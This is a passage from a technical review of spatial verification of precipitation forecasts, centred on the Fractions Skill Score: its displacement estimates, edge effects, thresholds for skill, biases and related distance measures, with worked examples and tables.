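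Skok and Roberts (2018), in *Estimating the displacement in precipitation forecasts using the Fractions Skill Score*, therefore recommend a version that adjusts for overlap. *A New Spatial Distance Metric for Verification of Precipitation* (2022) describes such an adjustment for a related measure. It removes the overlapping part of the two events, estimates the displacement of the rest, and multiplies the result by the share of the event that did not overlap. When the 3 by 3 block is two cells out of place, removing the overlap takes one column from each block, and the remaining two-column blocks are three cells apart. Two thirds of each block did not overlap, so the estimated displacement is 3 × 2/3 = 2 cells, which is correct.

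When a map has several events, the estimate is a kind of average in which the large ones dominate. In a wide window, a block of nine cells produces fractions nine times as large as a single cell does, and squaring them gives the block up to 81 times the weight. Skok and Roberts found that the estimate agrees well with the average distance to the nearest event in the other field if the events are similar in size. A single number for the whole map can also hide regional differences. Dey and colleagues developed a method to show these differences by finding, for each cell, the smallest neighbourhood in which two fields have similar average rain.

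A large frequency bias can make an estimate impossible. If the forecast and observed event areas differ by a factor of more than about 3.7, the FSS stays below 0.5 however wide the window. One test in *A New Spatial Distance Metric for Verification of Precipitation* used circular events with diameters of 20 and 10 cells, so their areas differed by a factor of four and the method gave no result. Percentile thresholds usually solve this problem, but not if rain covers 10 per cent of one map and only 1 per cent of the other, because the drier map has too few rainy cells to match.

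### Edges and missing cells

Near the edge of a map, part of the window falls outside it, and researchers handle this in different ways. Roberts and Lean count cells outside the map as having no event. Antonio and Aitchison fill them with a mirror image of the cells inside, which keeps the average fraction equal to the base rate. Others divide by the number of valid cells in the window. *Boundary-layer scheme selection outweighs microphysics in WRF simulations* (2026), on extreme rain in Kerala, does this so that cells over the Arabian Sea do not dilute windows on the coast. *Cumulus parameterization controls simulated rainfall more than microphysics* (2026), on the western Himalaya, does the same because up to about 30 per cent of a large window can be invalid near the northern edge of its region. A fourth option is to use only windows that fit entirely on the map.

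This choice can change the score more than switching to a different forecast does. In the following example, the event is in the first column of the map, the forecast puts it four columns to the right, and w is 9.

| Treatment of the edge | FSS |
|---|---|
| No events outside the map | 0.71 |
| Mirror image | 0.69 |
| Divide by valid cells | 0.82 |
| Only complete windows | 0.33 |
| Same displacement far from any edge | 0.56 |

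Skok calculated that a nearby border can raise the FSS of a displaced cell by up to 33 per cent. With no events outside the map, this maximum occurs at w = 2d when the observed event lies at the edge. About half of the observed event's windows are then missing, so the score is 2/3 instead of 1/2. A study that compares FSS values from different sources should therefore check that the sources treat edges in the same way.

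### What counts as a good forecast

Other neighbourhood scores use the same windows but different criteria for a good forecast. *A framework for neighbourhood verification of high resolution spatial forecasts* (Ebert, 2009) classifies them by these criteria. The table applies five of these scores to the single event that the forecast places four cells to the side, on a grid so large that the event is very rare.

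| Method | A good forecast has | w = 1 | w = 5 | w = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions Skill Score | the observed share of event cells in each window | 0 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Neighbourhood maximum, CSI | an event in a window whenever the observations have one there | 0 | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| Brier Divergence Skill Score | fractions closer to the observed ones than those of an outside reference | −1.00 | −0.60 | 0.11 |
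| Multi-event contingency table, Hanssen-Kuipers score | at least one event close to each observed event | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| High-Resolution Assessment, probability at the observed event | a high probability of what was observed, based on the surrounding cells | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |

At w = 9, the same forecast scores perfectly by one method and very poorly by another. The multi-event contingency table counts a hit when the event is observed at the centre of a window and forecast in at least one of the window's cells. In this example it also counts 80 false alarms, but on a very large grid they hardly affect the Hanssen-Kuipers score. This method suits emergency services that want to know whether heavy rain is likely nearby. Ebert used it to compare 42 days of Australian rain forecasts with rain gauge measurements. For daily rain above 5 mm, a window about 100 km wide worked best, and heavier rain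 needed a wider window.

The oldest approach, upscaling, averages the amounts in both fields over larger areas and then applies the usual scores. By this measure, a forecast is good if its average amount is right, which is what matters for river flow. Upscaling averages before applying a threshold, whereas the FSS applies the threshold first. If a single cell has 10 mm of rain and its neighbours have none, the average over a 5 by 5 window is 0.4 mm. With a threshold of 1 mm, the event disappears from the upscaled map but still gives a fraction of 1/25 in the FSS.

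Ebert compared upscaling and the FSS on a forecast of thunderstorms near Brisbane in November 2008, chosen because it looked good despite putting the rain slightly too far east. Cell by cell, the forecast's Gilbert skill score was only 0.27 for rain above 0.2 mm per hour and 0.15 for rain above 10 mm per hour. After upscaling, this score was highest at a width of 45 km and a threshold of 2 mm per hour. The FSS kept improving as the window grew, and was higher for light rain than for heavy rain.

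### Contingency tables for neighbourhoods

The neighbourhood-maximum method checks whether each window contains at least one forecast event and whether it contains at least one observed event, then fills in the usual table of hits, misses and false alarms. This widens every event cell into a block of w by w cells. For the single displaced event at w = 5, the two blocks of 25 cells share 5 cells and together cover 45, so CSI is 5/45, or 0.11. At w = 9, they share 45 cells and cover 117, so CSI is 0.38. In general, CSI is (w − d)/(w + d) when w is greater than the displacement d.

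The CSI rises from 0 to 0.38 because the event has changed, from rain in a given cell to rain within two cells of it and then within four, while the forecast has stayed the same. A wider event is more common and easier to hit by chance. On a grid of 100 by 100 cells, two randomly placed event cells have a 0.01 per cent chance of coinciding, but if each is widened to 9 by 9 cells, the chance that they overlap is almost 3 per cent. With a wide enough window, even a large position error can score well. A forecast that is 40 cells off has a CSI of 0.34 at w = 81, almost as high as the 0.38 for a four-cell error at w = 9. CSI values are therefore comparable only between forecasts of the same cases, at the same threshold and width in kilometres.

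Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *MW-Nowcast*, compare AI forecasts of extreme rain by their CSI in windows of 5 by 5 cells on a 2 km grid. Their Microsoft model scores as well nearly six hours ahead as an earlier model, NowcastNet, does three hours ahead. All the models are scored with the same window, so the ranking is fair at a tolerance of a few kilometres, but the values are of little use for comparing these models with one scored on another grid.

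Widening also distorts the frequency bias. A forecast with a solid 5 by 5 block of event cells around a single observed one has 25 times too many event cells, but after both fields are widened to w = 9, the factor is only 2.1. Widening inflates the coverage of scattered events. A forecast with one event cell at the centre of every 9 by 9 block has events in just 1.2 per cent of cells, but after widening it covers the whole map and captures every observed event.

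Stein and Stoop (2018), in *New neighborhood-based contingency tables*, propose avoiding this distortion by pairing misses with false alarms within each window and replacing each pair with a hit and a correct negative. Any surplus of misses or false alarms remains, so the frequency bias doesn't change. For the single displaced event, summing the tables from all windows gives the same CSI as the neighbourhood-maximum method.

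### A reference from outside the forecast

The denominator of the FSS includes the forecast's own fractions, so each forecast is measured against a different reference. Stein and Stoop later introduced the Brier Divergence Skill Score, which uses one reference for all forecasts. Antonio gives its formula as

BDnSS = 1 − Σ(f − o)² / Σ(c − o)²

where c stands for the fractions of a reference forecast, such as a climatological one. The score treats each fraction as the probability of the event at that place.

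For a very rare event, the climatological fractions are close to zero, and the score for a single cell displaced by d cells is 1 − 2d/w when the window width w is at least d. This score is negative until w reaches 2d, while an empty forecast scores about 0. A forecast that is four cells off is therefore better than an empty one only if the window is more than eight cells wide. The FSS also gives the empty forecast 0, but it ranks the displaced forecast higher once w exceeds four. The two scores can disagree about whether a near miss is better than an empty map, even with the same windows and fractions.

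### Comparing a neighbourhood with one observation

Many regions have no gridded observations, only weather stations or buoys. The High-Resolution Assessment (HiRA) method can use these point observations without smoothing either field. It treats all forecast cells in the window around an observation as equally likely outcomes, like the members of an ensemble, and scores them with measures for probability forecasts. *An approach to the verification of high-resolution ocean models using spatial methods* (Crocker, Maksymczuk and colleagues, 2020) applies HiRA to sea temperature and uses the continuous ranked probability score, which equals the absolute error when the window has only one cell.

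HiRA penalises forecasts of small events more than the FSS does. At w = 9, one forecast event cell among 81 gives a probability of 1.2 per cent where the event occurred. The FSS spreads the observed event over the same number of cells, so the forecast and observed fractions are both small and match.

Crocker and colleagues compared two models of the seas around north-western Europe, with grids of 7 km and 1.5 km. Using HiRA, they found improvements in the finer model that did not show up in a cell-by-cell comparison. For a fair comparison, the windows must cover about the same area in both models, so the finer model's windows contain many more cells. Windows that are too large include water unrelated to the observation, and the maximum useful width is smaller near a coast or a river mouth than in the open ocean. Coasts also cause problems because HiRA drops an observation for a given width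 if any cell in its window is invalid.

### Smoothing on a sphere

On a flat, regular grid, running totals allow the fractions to be calculated quickly for any neighbourhood width. This doesn't work on a globe with uneven cells, and the direct method is slow because it measures the distance from each grid point to every other one. Skok and Kosovelj needed 11 hours for one field, even though they measured distances in a straight line through the Earth, which is about 50 times faster than measuring them along the surface and selects the same points.

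Their first algorithm sorts the grid points into nested boxes and stores the total for each box. To smooth around a point, it skips boxes entirely outside the radius, uses the stored totals of boxes entirely inside, and looks inside only those that cross the boundary. Their second algorithm takes the total for a nearby point, subtracts the values at points no longer within the radius and adds the values at new ones. It is much faster but needs lists of these changes, which took about 23 hours to prepare for 16 radii with ten processor threads. The table gives times for one field of ECMWF's rain forecast on a single thread.

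| Smoothing radius | Nested boxes | Stored changes | Size of the stored lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 km | 34 seconds | 0.3 seconds | 1.2 GB |
| 1,000 km | 8 minutes | 3 seconds | 12 GB |
| 10,000 km | 70 minutes | 45 seconds | 70 GB |

Rounding errors build up in the second algorithm because each total depends on earlier ones, but in a test on one rain field they stayed below 0.01 mm in six hours.

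Both algorithms also use the area weights to handle missing data, setting the area of a missing point to zero so that it drops out of the average. If a point is missing from only one field, Skok and Kosovelj advise removing it from the other before smoothing. Their version of the FSS uses a round window and applies the area weights in both the smoothing and the score.

As a demonstration, they scored ECMWF forecasts of six-hour rainfall on 9 March 2022, made one, three, five and nine days ahead. The FSS ranked the forecasts as expected, from one day ahead (best) to nine days ahead (worst). For rain above 0.1 mm, most values were above 0.7 even at nine days. Above 10 mm, the nine-day forecast scored as low as 0.1 with small windows. The test is weak evidence of ECMWF's real accuracy because it covers only one date and compares the forecasts with the same model's short-range rain instead of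 independent observations.

The high scores for light rain come mainly from the tropics, where a broad belt of rain moves little from day to day. Over Indonesia and the surrounding seas, the nine-day forecast of light rain scored almost as well as the one-day forecast. To score a region, Skok and Kosovelj smooth the fields over the whole globe and then add up the errors only within the region, which avoids artificial edges.

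They also tried a version without a threshold, the Continuous Smoothing Skill Score, which compares smoothed amounts and raises the differences to a power p chosen by the user. With p = 2, as in the FSS, heavy rain dominates. The tropics account for 62 per cent of the sum of the observed amounts raised to this power, and the polar regions for less than 2 per cent, although they cover 13 per cent of the Earth. With p = 0.5, the polar share rises to about 10 per cent. The choice of p also affects how well the score separates good forecasts from bad. With p = 2 and a very large radius, the one-day and nine-day forecasts scored almost the same, but with p = 1 or 0.5 the one-day forecast scored better at every radius.

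## When a high Fractions Skill Score does not mean skill

Despite its name, the FSS is not a skill score in the usual sense, because a score of zero does not mean that a forecast performs as well as a reference forecast. The FSS is zero only when no window contains both a forecast and an observed event, and in wide windows almost any forecast scores far above zero. Users therefore need a minimum score for calling a forecast useful.

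### The customary bar

Most studies use the bar that Roberts and Lean proposed in 2008:

useful FSS = 0.5 + b/2

Here b is the observed base rate, so the threshold is 0.55 for an event that covers 10 per cent of the map. Roberts and Lean described this threshold as the score that a forecast with the value b everywhere would get at a width of one cell. Antonio and Aitchison, following an earlier remark by Skok, show that such a forecast gets a different score.

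In the formula for the FSS, the mean squared difference in the numerator is b(1 − b) for a uniform forecast of b. At a width of one cell the observed fractions are zeros and ones, so in the denominator their squares average b. The customary bar follows only if the squared forecast fractions also average b:

1 − b(1 − b) / (b + b) = 0.5 + b/2

A random map of zeros and ones with event frequency b has a mean square of b, but a uniform forecast of b has a mean square of b². The skill threshold therefore uses a uniform forecast in the numerator and a random one in the denominator. Using the same forecast in both places gives much lower values.

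| Forecast in the numerator | Forecast in the denominator | Score | Score for b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Random | 0.5 + b/2 | 0.55 |
| Uniform | Uniform | 2b/(1 + b) | 0.18 |
| Random | Random | b | 0.10 |

Antonio and Aitchison also make the mixed substitution in the other form of the score, 2Σfo / (Σf² + Σo²), and get b instead of 0.5 + b/2. The two forms give the same value for any real forecast, so the customary threshold of 0.5 + b/2 is not the score of any single forecast.

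The skill threshold can be far too strict for narrow windows. Suppose the event occurs in one cell of a 100 by 100 grid and the forecast puts it four cells to the side. At w = 5 the FSS is 0.20, well below the threshold of about 0.5, but a forecast that placed the event at random would score only about 0.0025 on average.

The usual threshold for a useful Fractions Skill Score (FSS), 0.5 plus half the observed event frequency, can be far too lenient in wide windows. For two unrelated random maps, each with events in 5 per cent of cells, the threshold is 0.525. Their FSS is about 0.32 in windows 3 cells wide and 0.57 in windows 5 cells wide, so at the larger width one random map counts as a useful forecast of the other. Skok and Roberts showed in 2016 that random maps reach the threshold when a window contains about one event cell on average.

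### Means, variability and correlation

To find a better bar, Antonio and Aitchison split the FSS into simpler statistics. For a given window width, let m_f and m_o be the means of the forecast and observed fractions, s_f and s_o their standard deviations, and r the correlation between them. The mean product of the two fields is m_f·m_o + r·s_f·s_o, and the mean square of each field is its squared mean plus its squared standard deviation. Substituting these gives

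FSS = 2(m_f·m_o + r·s_f·s_o) / (m_f² + m_o² + s_f² + s_o²)

Widening the window smooths the fractions, so their standard deviations shrink at a rate that depends on how the events cluster. If event cells are scattered independently, the variance of the fractions is b(1 − b)/w². If they form large areas of rain, the variance is greater, because neighbouring cells tend to have the same value and averaging them removes less of the variation. The means stay the same unless the treatment of the map's edges changes them.

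In very wide windows, therefore, only the means matter. If B is the frequency bias, m_f/m_o, the score approaches

2B / (1 + B²)

As the window widens, the Fractions Skill Score of a forecast with the right number of event cells approaches 1, whatever its correlation with the observations. Such a forecast will therefore pass any fixed threshold below 1 in a wide enough window, even if it puts the rain on the wrong side of the map. At a frequency bias of 2 + √3 (about 3.73), the limit is exactly 0.5. With a larger bias, the score falls below 0.5 in very wide windows, although it can be higher in narrower ones.

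### The score of a random forecast

Antonio and Aitchison replace the customary bar with the score of a random forecast, in which each cell independently has an event with probability b. Its mean is b, its correlation with the observations is zero and the variance of its fractions is b(1 − b)/w². Substituting these values gives

FSS_random = 2b² / (2b² + b(1 − b)/w² + s_o²)

At w = 1 this equals b, and it rises as the window widens. The observed variance s_o² comes from the real data because real rain is clustered, so a random map of observations would give an unrealistic baseline.

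The table shows how high the correlation between forecast and observations must be to pass each of the two bars, for an event with a base rate of 0.1 and a forecast with the right frequency and variability. The values for observed variability at widths above 1 are assumed, and fall gradually as they would for clustered rain.

| Width w | s_o/b | Random forecast's FSS | Correlation needed to beat random | Correlation needed to pass 0.55 |
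|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| 31 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| 101 | 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.44 | any, even −1 |

As the window widens, the threshold based on a random forecast becomes harder to pass, but the customary threshold for skill becomes easier, until even a perfectly wrong forecast can pass it.

The random-forecast benchmark is also biased, however. Scattered random events average out in wide windows, so the random forecast becomes an almost flat field with the right mean. A realistic forecast keeps its large areas of rain and loses score when it puts them in the wrong place. In very wide windows it needs a correlation of nearly 0.5 to beat the random forecast, close to the 0.5 that a realistic map needs to beat a flat one on squared error. A forecast with a correlation of 0.3 can fail this test and still contain useful information about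 where it will rain. Antonio and Aitchison suggest comparing forecasts with climatology or persistence (the assumption that current conditions will continue) instead. Those references have to be scored from data, because the formula would require their correlation with the observations.

### Rain in East Africa

Antonio and Aitchison tested both bars on ECMWF rain forecasts for equatorial East Africa, using satellite estimates as the observations. They used six-hour totals on a grid of about 11 km and counted the wettest 10 per cent of cells in each field as events, which puts the customary bar at 0.55. They also scored randomly generated maps, and the results were almost identical to those from their formula.

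For the last six hours of 15 March 2019, the forecast beat the random one only at widths below about 200 km. It passed the customary threshold for a useful forecast at a width of about 2,500 km, or around 2,000 km according to the preprint by Antonio and Aitchison. The forecast was most misleading at that scale, because the forecast and observed fractions had a clearly negative correlation, with their highest values in different parts of the region.

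For the first six hours of 31 May, the forecast passed the customary threshold for usefulness at a width of about 1,500 km but did not beat the random forecast at any width. Its correlation with the observations improved as the window widened, but the forecast rain was more concentrated than the observed rain, and this excess variability cancelled the gain. On 1 March the threshold was instead too strict, because the forecast beat the random one at every width but fell short of the threshold at widths below about 100 km.

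Antonio and Aitchison chose these cases because they were striking, so the cases do not show how often the two bars disagree. The largest windows are also a weak test of the forecasts. The region is only about 3,000 km across, so most windows 2,500 km wide extend well beyond its edges, where Antonio and Aitchison filled in a mirror image of the rain inside.

On 16 March, the forecast's FSS fell below the random score at a window width of about 1,000 km and rose above it again at about 3,500 km. A forecast can thus lose skill as the window widens and then regain it, although users of the FSS often look for a single scale beyond which a forecast has skill. This can happen because the correlation in narrow windows depends on the positions of individual storms, while in wide windows it depends on which parts of the region get the most rain.

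For example, suppose a map has a western and an eastern half of 100 cells each. Rain falls in 10 western and 20 eastern cells. The forecast has rain in 20 western cells, including the 10 where it fell, and in 10 of the 20 rainy eastern cells. Cell by cell, there are 20 hits, 10 misses and 10 false alarms. The FSS is 0.67 and the correlation is 0.61, while a random forecast would have an FSS of 0.15. If we instead compare only the share of rainy cells in each half, the forecast has 0.2 in the west and 0.1 in the east, and the observations have 0.1 and 0.2. The correlation falls to −1, but the FSS rises to 0.80, well above the usual threshold of 0.575. A random forecast would score higher still, at 0.92.

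These results do not rule out using the customary bar to estimate displacement, which Antonio and Aitchison treat as a separate problem with its own definition of "useful". In their preprint, they say the bar seems to work well for this, since for small events the FSS reaches about 0.5 when the window is twice as wide as the displacement. The published version is more cautious and refers readers to Skok and Roberts and to tests on geometric shapes. In those tests, the estimate was often undefined if a field had no events, and it depended on where the events lay within the map.

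### Rewards for forecasting the event too often

Passing the random bar shows that a forecast is better than chance, but a higher FSS does not always mean a better forecast. Antonio examined this by changing one type of error at a time and checking whether the score improved. If C = s_o/m_o is the observed variability relative to the mean, and v = s_f/s_o is the forecast variability relative to the observed, the FSS becomes

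FSS = 2(B + v·C²·r) / (1 + B² + C²(1 + v²))

A forecast without errors has B, v and r all equal to 1. The table shows the effect of changing only the frequency bias of a forecast with the right variability and a correlation of 0.5, with C = 1. The last column gives the Brier Divergence Skill Score, which compares the forecast's error with that of an outside reference, here one with the right mean and variability but no correlation with the observations.

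| Frequency bias B | FSS | Brier Divergence Skill Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.688 | 0.455 |
| 1.00 | 0.750 | 0.500 |
| 1.30 | 0.768 | 0.455 |
| 1.67 | 0.750 | 0.278 |
| 2.00 | 0.714 | 0 |

Forecasting the event 30 per cent too often raises the FSS from 0.750 to 0.768, while forecasting it 30 per cent too rarely lowers it to 0.688. Any excess of up to 67 per cent scores better than the correct frequency. This happens because the denominator includes the forecast's own fractions. In units of m_o², the extra events increase the squared error from 1.00 to 1.09 and the denominator from 4.00 to 4.69, so the ratio falls and the FSS rises. The Brier Divergence Skill Score has a fixed denominator and is always highest at the correct frequency.

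Setting the derivative to zero gives the frequency bias with the highest FSS:

B_best = √(1 + C²(1 + v²) + v²C⁴r²) − v·C²·r

The frequency bias that maximises the FSS is 1 for a perfect forecast and approaches 1 in very wide windows, where C, the variability of the fractions relative to their mean, is close to zero. Otherwise it is usually above 1, so over-forecasting raises the score. The gain grows as the correlation between forecast and observed fractions falls. With C = 1 and no correlation, forecasting the event 73 per cent too often raises the FSS from 0.50 to 0.58.

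Whether over-forecasting raises the FSS depends on where the extra events fall. The calculation assumes that they leave the variability of the forecast fractions unchanged, so they must be more evenly spread. If every forecast fraction is instead 30 per cent too high, the mean and the standard deviation both rise by 30 per cent, and the FSS falls from 0.750 to 0.725. This kind of over-forecasting does not raise the FSS at any correlation above −1/C².

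Real forecasts show both outcomes. In *Boundary-layer scheme selection outweighs microphysics in WRF simulations*, one of twelve model runs for the 2018 Kerala floods had 30 per cent too much rain and by far the largest RMSE. It still reached the customary minimum FSS for rain above 50 mm per day with windows only three cells wide, which the study attributes to the run's broad coverage. Sunil (2026), in *Sensitivity of 9 km WRF Rainfall Simulations to Cumulus and Microphysics Schemes*, found the opposite for heavy rain in the western Himalaya in July 2023. Three runs were about 10 mm per day too wet, against an observed average of 23 mm. They detected 68 per cent of the cells with more than 35 mm, compared with 53 per cent for three runs with almost no overall bias. Their FSS was slightly higher at the scale of single cells, 0.512 against 0.507, but lower in windows nine cells wide, 0.788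 against 0.820. The lower score in the wider windows fits the formula, because a frequency bias always lowers FSS when windows are very wide.

### Rewards for too little variability

Squared error rewards blurred forecasts, and smoothing both fields weakens that reward but does not remove it. If the frequency is right, the Brier Divergence Skill Score is highest at v = r, where plain squared error is lowest. For the FSS, the best v lies between r and 1. It is close to r in wide windows and close to 1 in narrow ones, where C is large. With C = 1 and r = 0.5, it is about 0.65.

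Antonio also estimates that, at a correlation of 0.5, a forecaster can raise the FSS by about 0.01 or less this way, and the Brier Divergence Skill Score by about 0.1. He concludes that the FSS is less vulnerable to the double penalty. His formulas support that conclusion but give a smaller contrast between the two scores.

| C | FSS with correct variability | Best possible FSS | Gain in FSS | Gain in Brier Divergence Skill Score |
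|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.550 | 0.552 | 0.002 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.600 | 0.608 | 0.008 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.774 | 0.024 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.900 | 0.919 | 0.019 | 0.125 |

The gain in FSS is below 0.01 only when C is above about 1.8 (narrow windows or rare events) or below about 0.3 (very wide windows or common events). FSS and the Brier Divergence Skill Score also have different scales. In wide windows with C = 1, a random forecast already has an FSS of 0.67, which leaves 0.33 for improvement. Dividing the gain of 0.024 by 0.33 gives about 0.07, a little over half of the gain in the Brier Divergence Skill Score.

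Changing one error at a time has limits here too, because the three errors usually change together in real forecasts. Antonio acknowledges that some combinations in the analysis cannot occur. For example, a negative correlation with a C above 1 can give a negative FSS, which is impossible for real fractions. The results show whether the score rises or falls when one error changes and the others stay the same, but they do not predict how a particular change to a model would affect the score.

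Antonio suggests looking at scores that measure the three errors separately. One is the Kling-Gupta efficiency, which hydrologists use to evaluate models of river flow. It is 1 minus the square root of the sum of three squared errors, which are the errors in the correlation, the ratio of the means and the ratio of the standard deviations. If the correlation stays the same, an error in frequency or variability can only lower the score. But blurring a forecast often raises its correlation, so these scores may reward some blur too. Meteorologists have little experience with them so far.

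### What percentile thresholds fix and hide

Percentile thresholds remove the reward for over-forecasting by giving both fields the same number of event cells. Antonio recommends using the FSS only with these thresholds. For events that are binary from the start, such as whether a place flooded, he recommends the Brier Divergence Skill Score instead, because there are no amounts to rank.

A percentile threshold uses only the ranking of the cells, so it hides bias in the amount of rain. If a model halves the rain everywhere, the same cells remain the wettest and the FSS does not change. *Dynamics and Model Representation* indicates how large this bias can be.

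*Dynamics and Model Representation of Two Contrasting Extreme Precipitation Events* (2025) studies storms in the Sahel and sets the rainfall threshold at the 95th percentile of each field. On average this was 53 mm in the satellite observations, but 26 and 32 mm in two model runs and 25.5 mm in ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. A cell with 26 mm in the first model run therefore counts as the same event as a cell with 53 mm in the observations. Publishing the threshold values next to the FSS, as this study does, lets readers see the bias.

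When the threshold is set separately for each day, every day with enough rainy cells has an event. The wettest 5 per cent of cells may have more than 50 mm on a stormy day and more than 1 mm on a quiet day. A score that combines such days is a poor measure of how well the model forecasts dangerous rain.

Percentile thresholds also fail to equalise the frequencies fully if the calculation treats cells outside the map as having no event, as a standard software implementation does. Suppose each field has one event cell, which is in the first column of the observations and four columns further right in the forecast, and w = 9. Only 45 windows on the map contain the observed event, but 81 contain the forecast one, so the mean forecast fraction is 1.8 times the observed one. Antonio and Aitchison avoid this by filling the cells outside the map with a mirror image of the field, but wide windows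 near the edge then consist largely of copied rain.

### Days without events

The FSS is undefined when neither field has an event and 0 when only one does. A miss and a false alarm therefore get the same score (Mittermaier, 2021, *A “meta” analysis of the Fractions Skill Score*). The score is 0 whether the field with the event has a little rain or a lot (Mittermaier, 2018, *Understanding the characteristics of the Fractions Skill Score*).

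A correct forecast of a dry day thus gets no score, and the choice of which days to leave out can change the average. Suppose a forecast scores 0.8 on five days and 0 on three, and two more days have no event in either field. The average is 0.5 over the eight days with a score, 0.6 if the two dry days count as perfect, and 0.8 if the zeros are left out along with the dry days. Mittermaier warns against dropping the zeros, because they include the forecasts that failed completely. Leaving out scores close to zero is defensible only if there is evidence that they come from faults in the observations.

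Undefined scores can also cause software errors. In 2020 a user of MET, a verification package, reported that one day without events could make the combined FSS for all days undefined. Halley Gotway (2020), in *History for stat_analysis FSS*, found that this happened only if that day came first in the data, and a one-line change fixed it.

### Pooling and averaging

Mittermaier recommends summing the numerators and denominators separately over all days instead. A dry day then adds zero to both sums and needs no special treatment, while a miss or a false alarm still lowers the score.

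But pooling brings back a form of the double penalty. Suppose the same amount of rain falls on two days, and the forecast for the first day is perfect. The forecast for the second day is either empty or has one or more storms of the right size, each too far from the real storm for any window to contain both. In the table, the squared observed fractions add up to 100 on each day, and each forecast storm contributes 100 to the sum of the squared forecast fractions.

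| Forecast for the second day | FSS on the second day | Average of both days | Pooled FSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| No storm | 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| One storm in the wrong place | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Two storms in the wrong places | 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

All three forecasts have an FSS of 0 on the second day, but the forecast without a storm has the highest pooled score because its denominator is smallest. A forecaster who expects to misplace the storm by more than the window width therefore gets a higher pooled score by leaving it out. Averaging the daily scores avoids this, but gives a day with a single event cell as much weight as a day with widespread flooding.

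A single average score can hide a forecast that gets steadily worse. In the Kerala study, one run scored 0.866, 0.654 and 0.222 on three successive days, for rain above 50 mm and windows three cells wide. Its average of 0.58 doesn't show this decline. The best run scored 0.985, 0.961 and 0.925, so the gap between the two runs grew from 0.12 on the first day to 0.70 on the third.

### Different base rates

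FSS values for common and rare events are not directly comparable, because chance agreement is higher for common events. At a neighbourhood width of one cell, a random forecast has an expected FSS equal to the base rate. In the Himalayan study, the base rate was 0.790 for rain above 1 mm per day and 0.147 for rain above 50 mm, so an FSS of 0.7 at this width would be worse than random at the 1 mm threshold but far better than random at the 50 mm threshold.

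The next table shows skill relative to a random forecast, (FSS − b) / (1 − b), calculated from Sunil's average scores for the two groups of runs at a width of one cell.

| Runs | Threshold | Base rate | FSS | Skill relative to random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet | 20 mm | 0.324 | 0.598 | 0.41 |
| Wet | 35 mm | 0.198 | 0.512 | 0.39 |
| Nearly unbiased | 20 mm | 0.324 | 0.533 | 0.31 |
| Nearly unbiased | 35 mm | 0.198 | 0.507 | 0.39 |

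For the nearly unbiased runs, the FSS is lower at 35 mm than at 20 mm, but the skill is higher. Someone who looked only at the FSS would conclude that these models are worse at forecasting the heavier rain.

The customary minimum score rises with the base rate b, from 0.573 to 0.895 across Sunil's five thresholds, but it hardly separated the models. All nine runs passed it with windows three cells wide at the three highest thresholds, and the only difference at the two lowest was that four runs needed windows five cells wide. The base rate must also come from the observations. The MET manual wrongly described it as the forecast base rate, according to Halley Gotway's record of the exchange. If the event covers 10 per cent of the observed map and 30 per cent of the forecast map, that mistake raises the minimum score from 0.55 to 0.65.

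In wider windows, the random score also depends on how clustered the observed events are, so two regions with the same base rate can have different random scores. In the Kerala study, the base rate for rain above 50 mm was 0.359 and the customary threshold for skill was 0.679. One run exceeded that threshold only with windows nine cells wide, on a map of 21 by 17 points. At that width, a random forecast would exceed it too if smoothing had removed about half of the observed field's variance, which is plausible on such a small map. The run's score therefore does not establish skill at that scale.

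## Distances between forecast and observed event areas

The FSS measures displacement only indirectly, and it gives no estimate when the forecast and observed areas differ too much in size. Distance measures use the distances between the two event areas, so most give results in grid cells or kilometres.

### Distance maps

A distance map gives each cell its distance to the nearest event cell, so event cells have the value 0. Let F be the set of forecast event cells and O the set of observed ones, and let d(s, F) and d(s, O) be the distances from cell s to the nearest cell in each set. Fast algorithms can compute both maps even on large grids.

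The Hausdorff distance is the worst gap. It takes the event cell in either field that lies furthest from the other field's event area:

H = max( largest d(s, F) among cells in O, largest d(s, O) among cells in F )

The mean error distance (MED) is the average gap in one direction, so every comparison has two values:

MED from observed = (1/n_O) Σ d(s, F), summed over the n_O cells in O

MED from forecast = (1/n_F) Σ d(s, O), summed over the n_F cells in F

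Events that the forecast missed raise the MED from observed, and false alarms raise the MED from forecast.

Baddeley's delta compares the two distance maps over all N cells of the grid, including those without an event:

Δ = [ (1/N) Σ |min(d(s, F), c) − min(d(s, O), c)|^p ]^(1/p)

The usual choice for p is 2. All distances beyond the cut-off c count as equal. Without a cut-off, Δ approaches the Hausdorff distance as p grows. The formula follows Gilleland (2021), *Novel measures for summarizing high-resolution forecast performance*. The version in *Appendix C Verification Measures* of the METplus MET manual leaves out the power p inside the sum.

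The centroid distance is the distance between the average position of the forecast event cells and that of the observed ones. Calculating it does not require a distance map.

To compare the four, we use the 3 by 3 block of rain at the left edge of the 10 by 10 grid, in rows 4 to 6. One forecast matches the block exactly but adds a stray cell at the right edge, in row 5, seven cells from the block. Another forecast only shifts the block four cells to the right.

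| Measure | Exact block plus stray cell | Block shifted 4 cells |
|---|---|---|
| Hausdorff distance | 7 | 4 |
| MED from observed | 0 | 3 |
| MED from forecast | 0.7 | 3 |
| Baddeley's delta, no cut-off | 2.07 | 2.62 |
| Baddeley's delta, cut-off of 3 cells | 0.56 | 1.43 |
| Centroid distance | 0.8 | 4 |

The stray cell raises the Hausdorff distance from 0 to 7, its distance from the nearest observed cell. By this measure, the forecast that matches all nine rainy cells is worse than the one that misses them all. The MED from observed stays at 0 because every observed cell has a forecast event in the same place, and the MED from forecast is only 7/10 because nine of the ten forecast cells are correct. Baddeley's delta falls between the Hausdorff distance and the MED because the stray cell changes the distance map in much of the right half of the grid, though a cut-off limits that effect.

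A user who cares about isolated, violent storms may want a measure that reacts to one cell. Gilleland recommends the Hausdorff distance for that purpose.

### Tests on simple shapes

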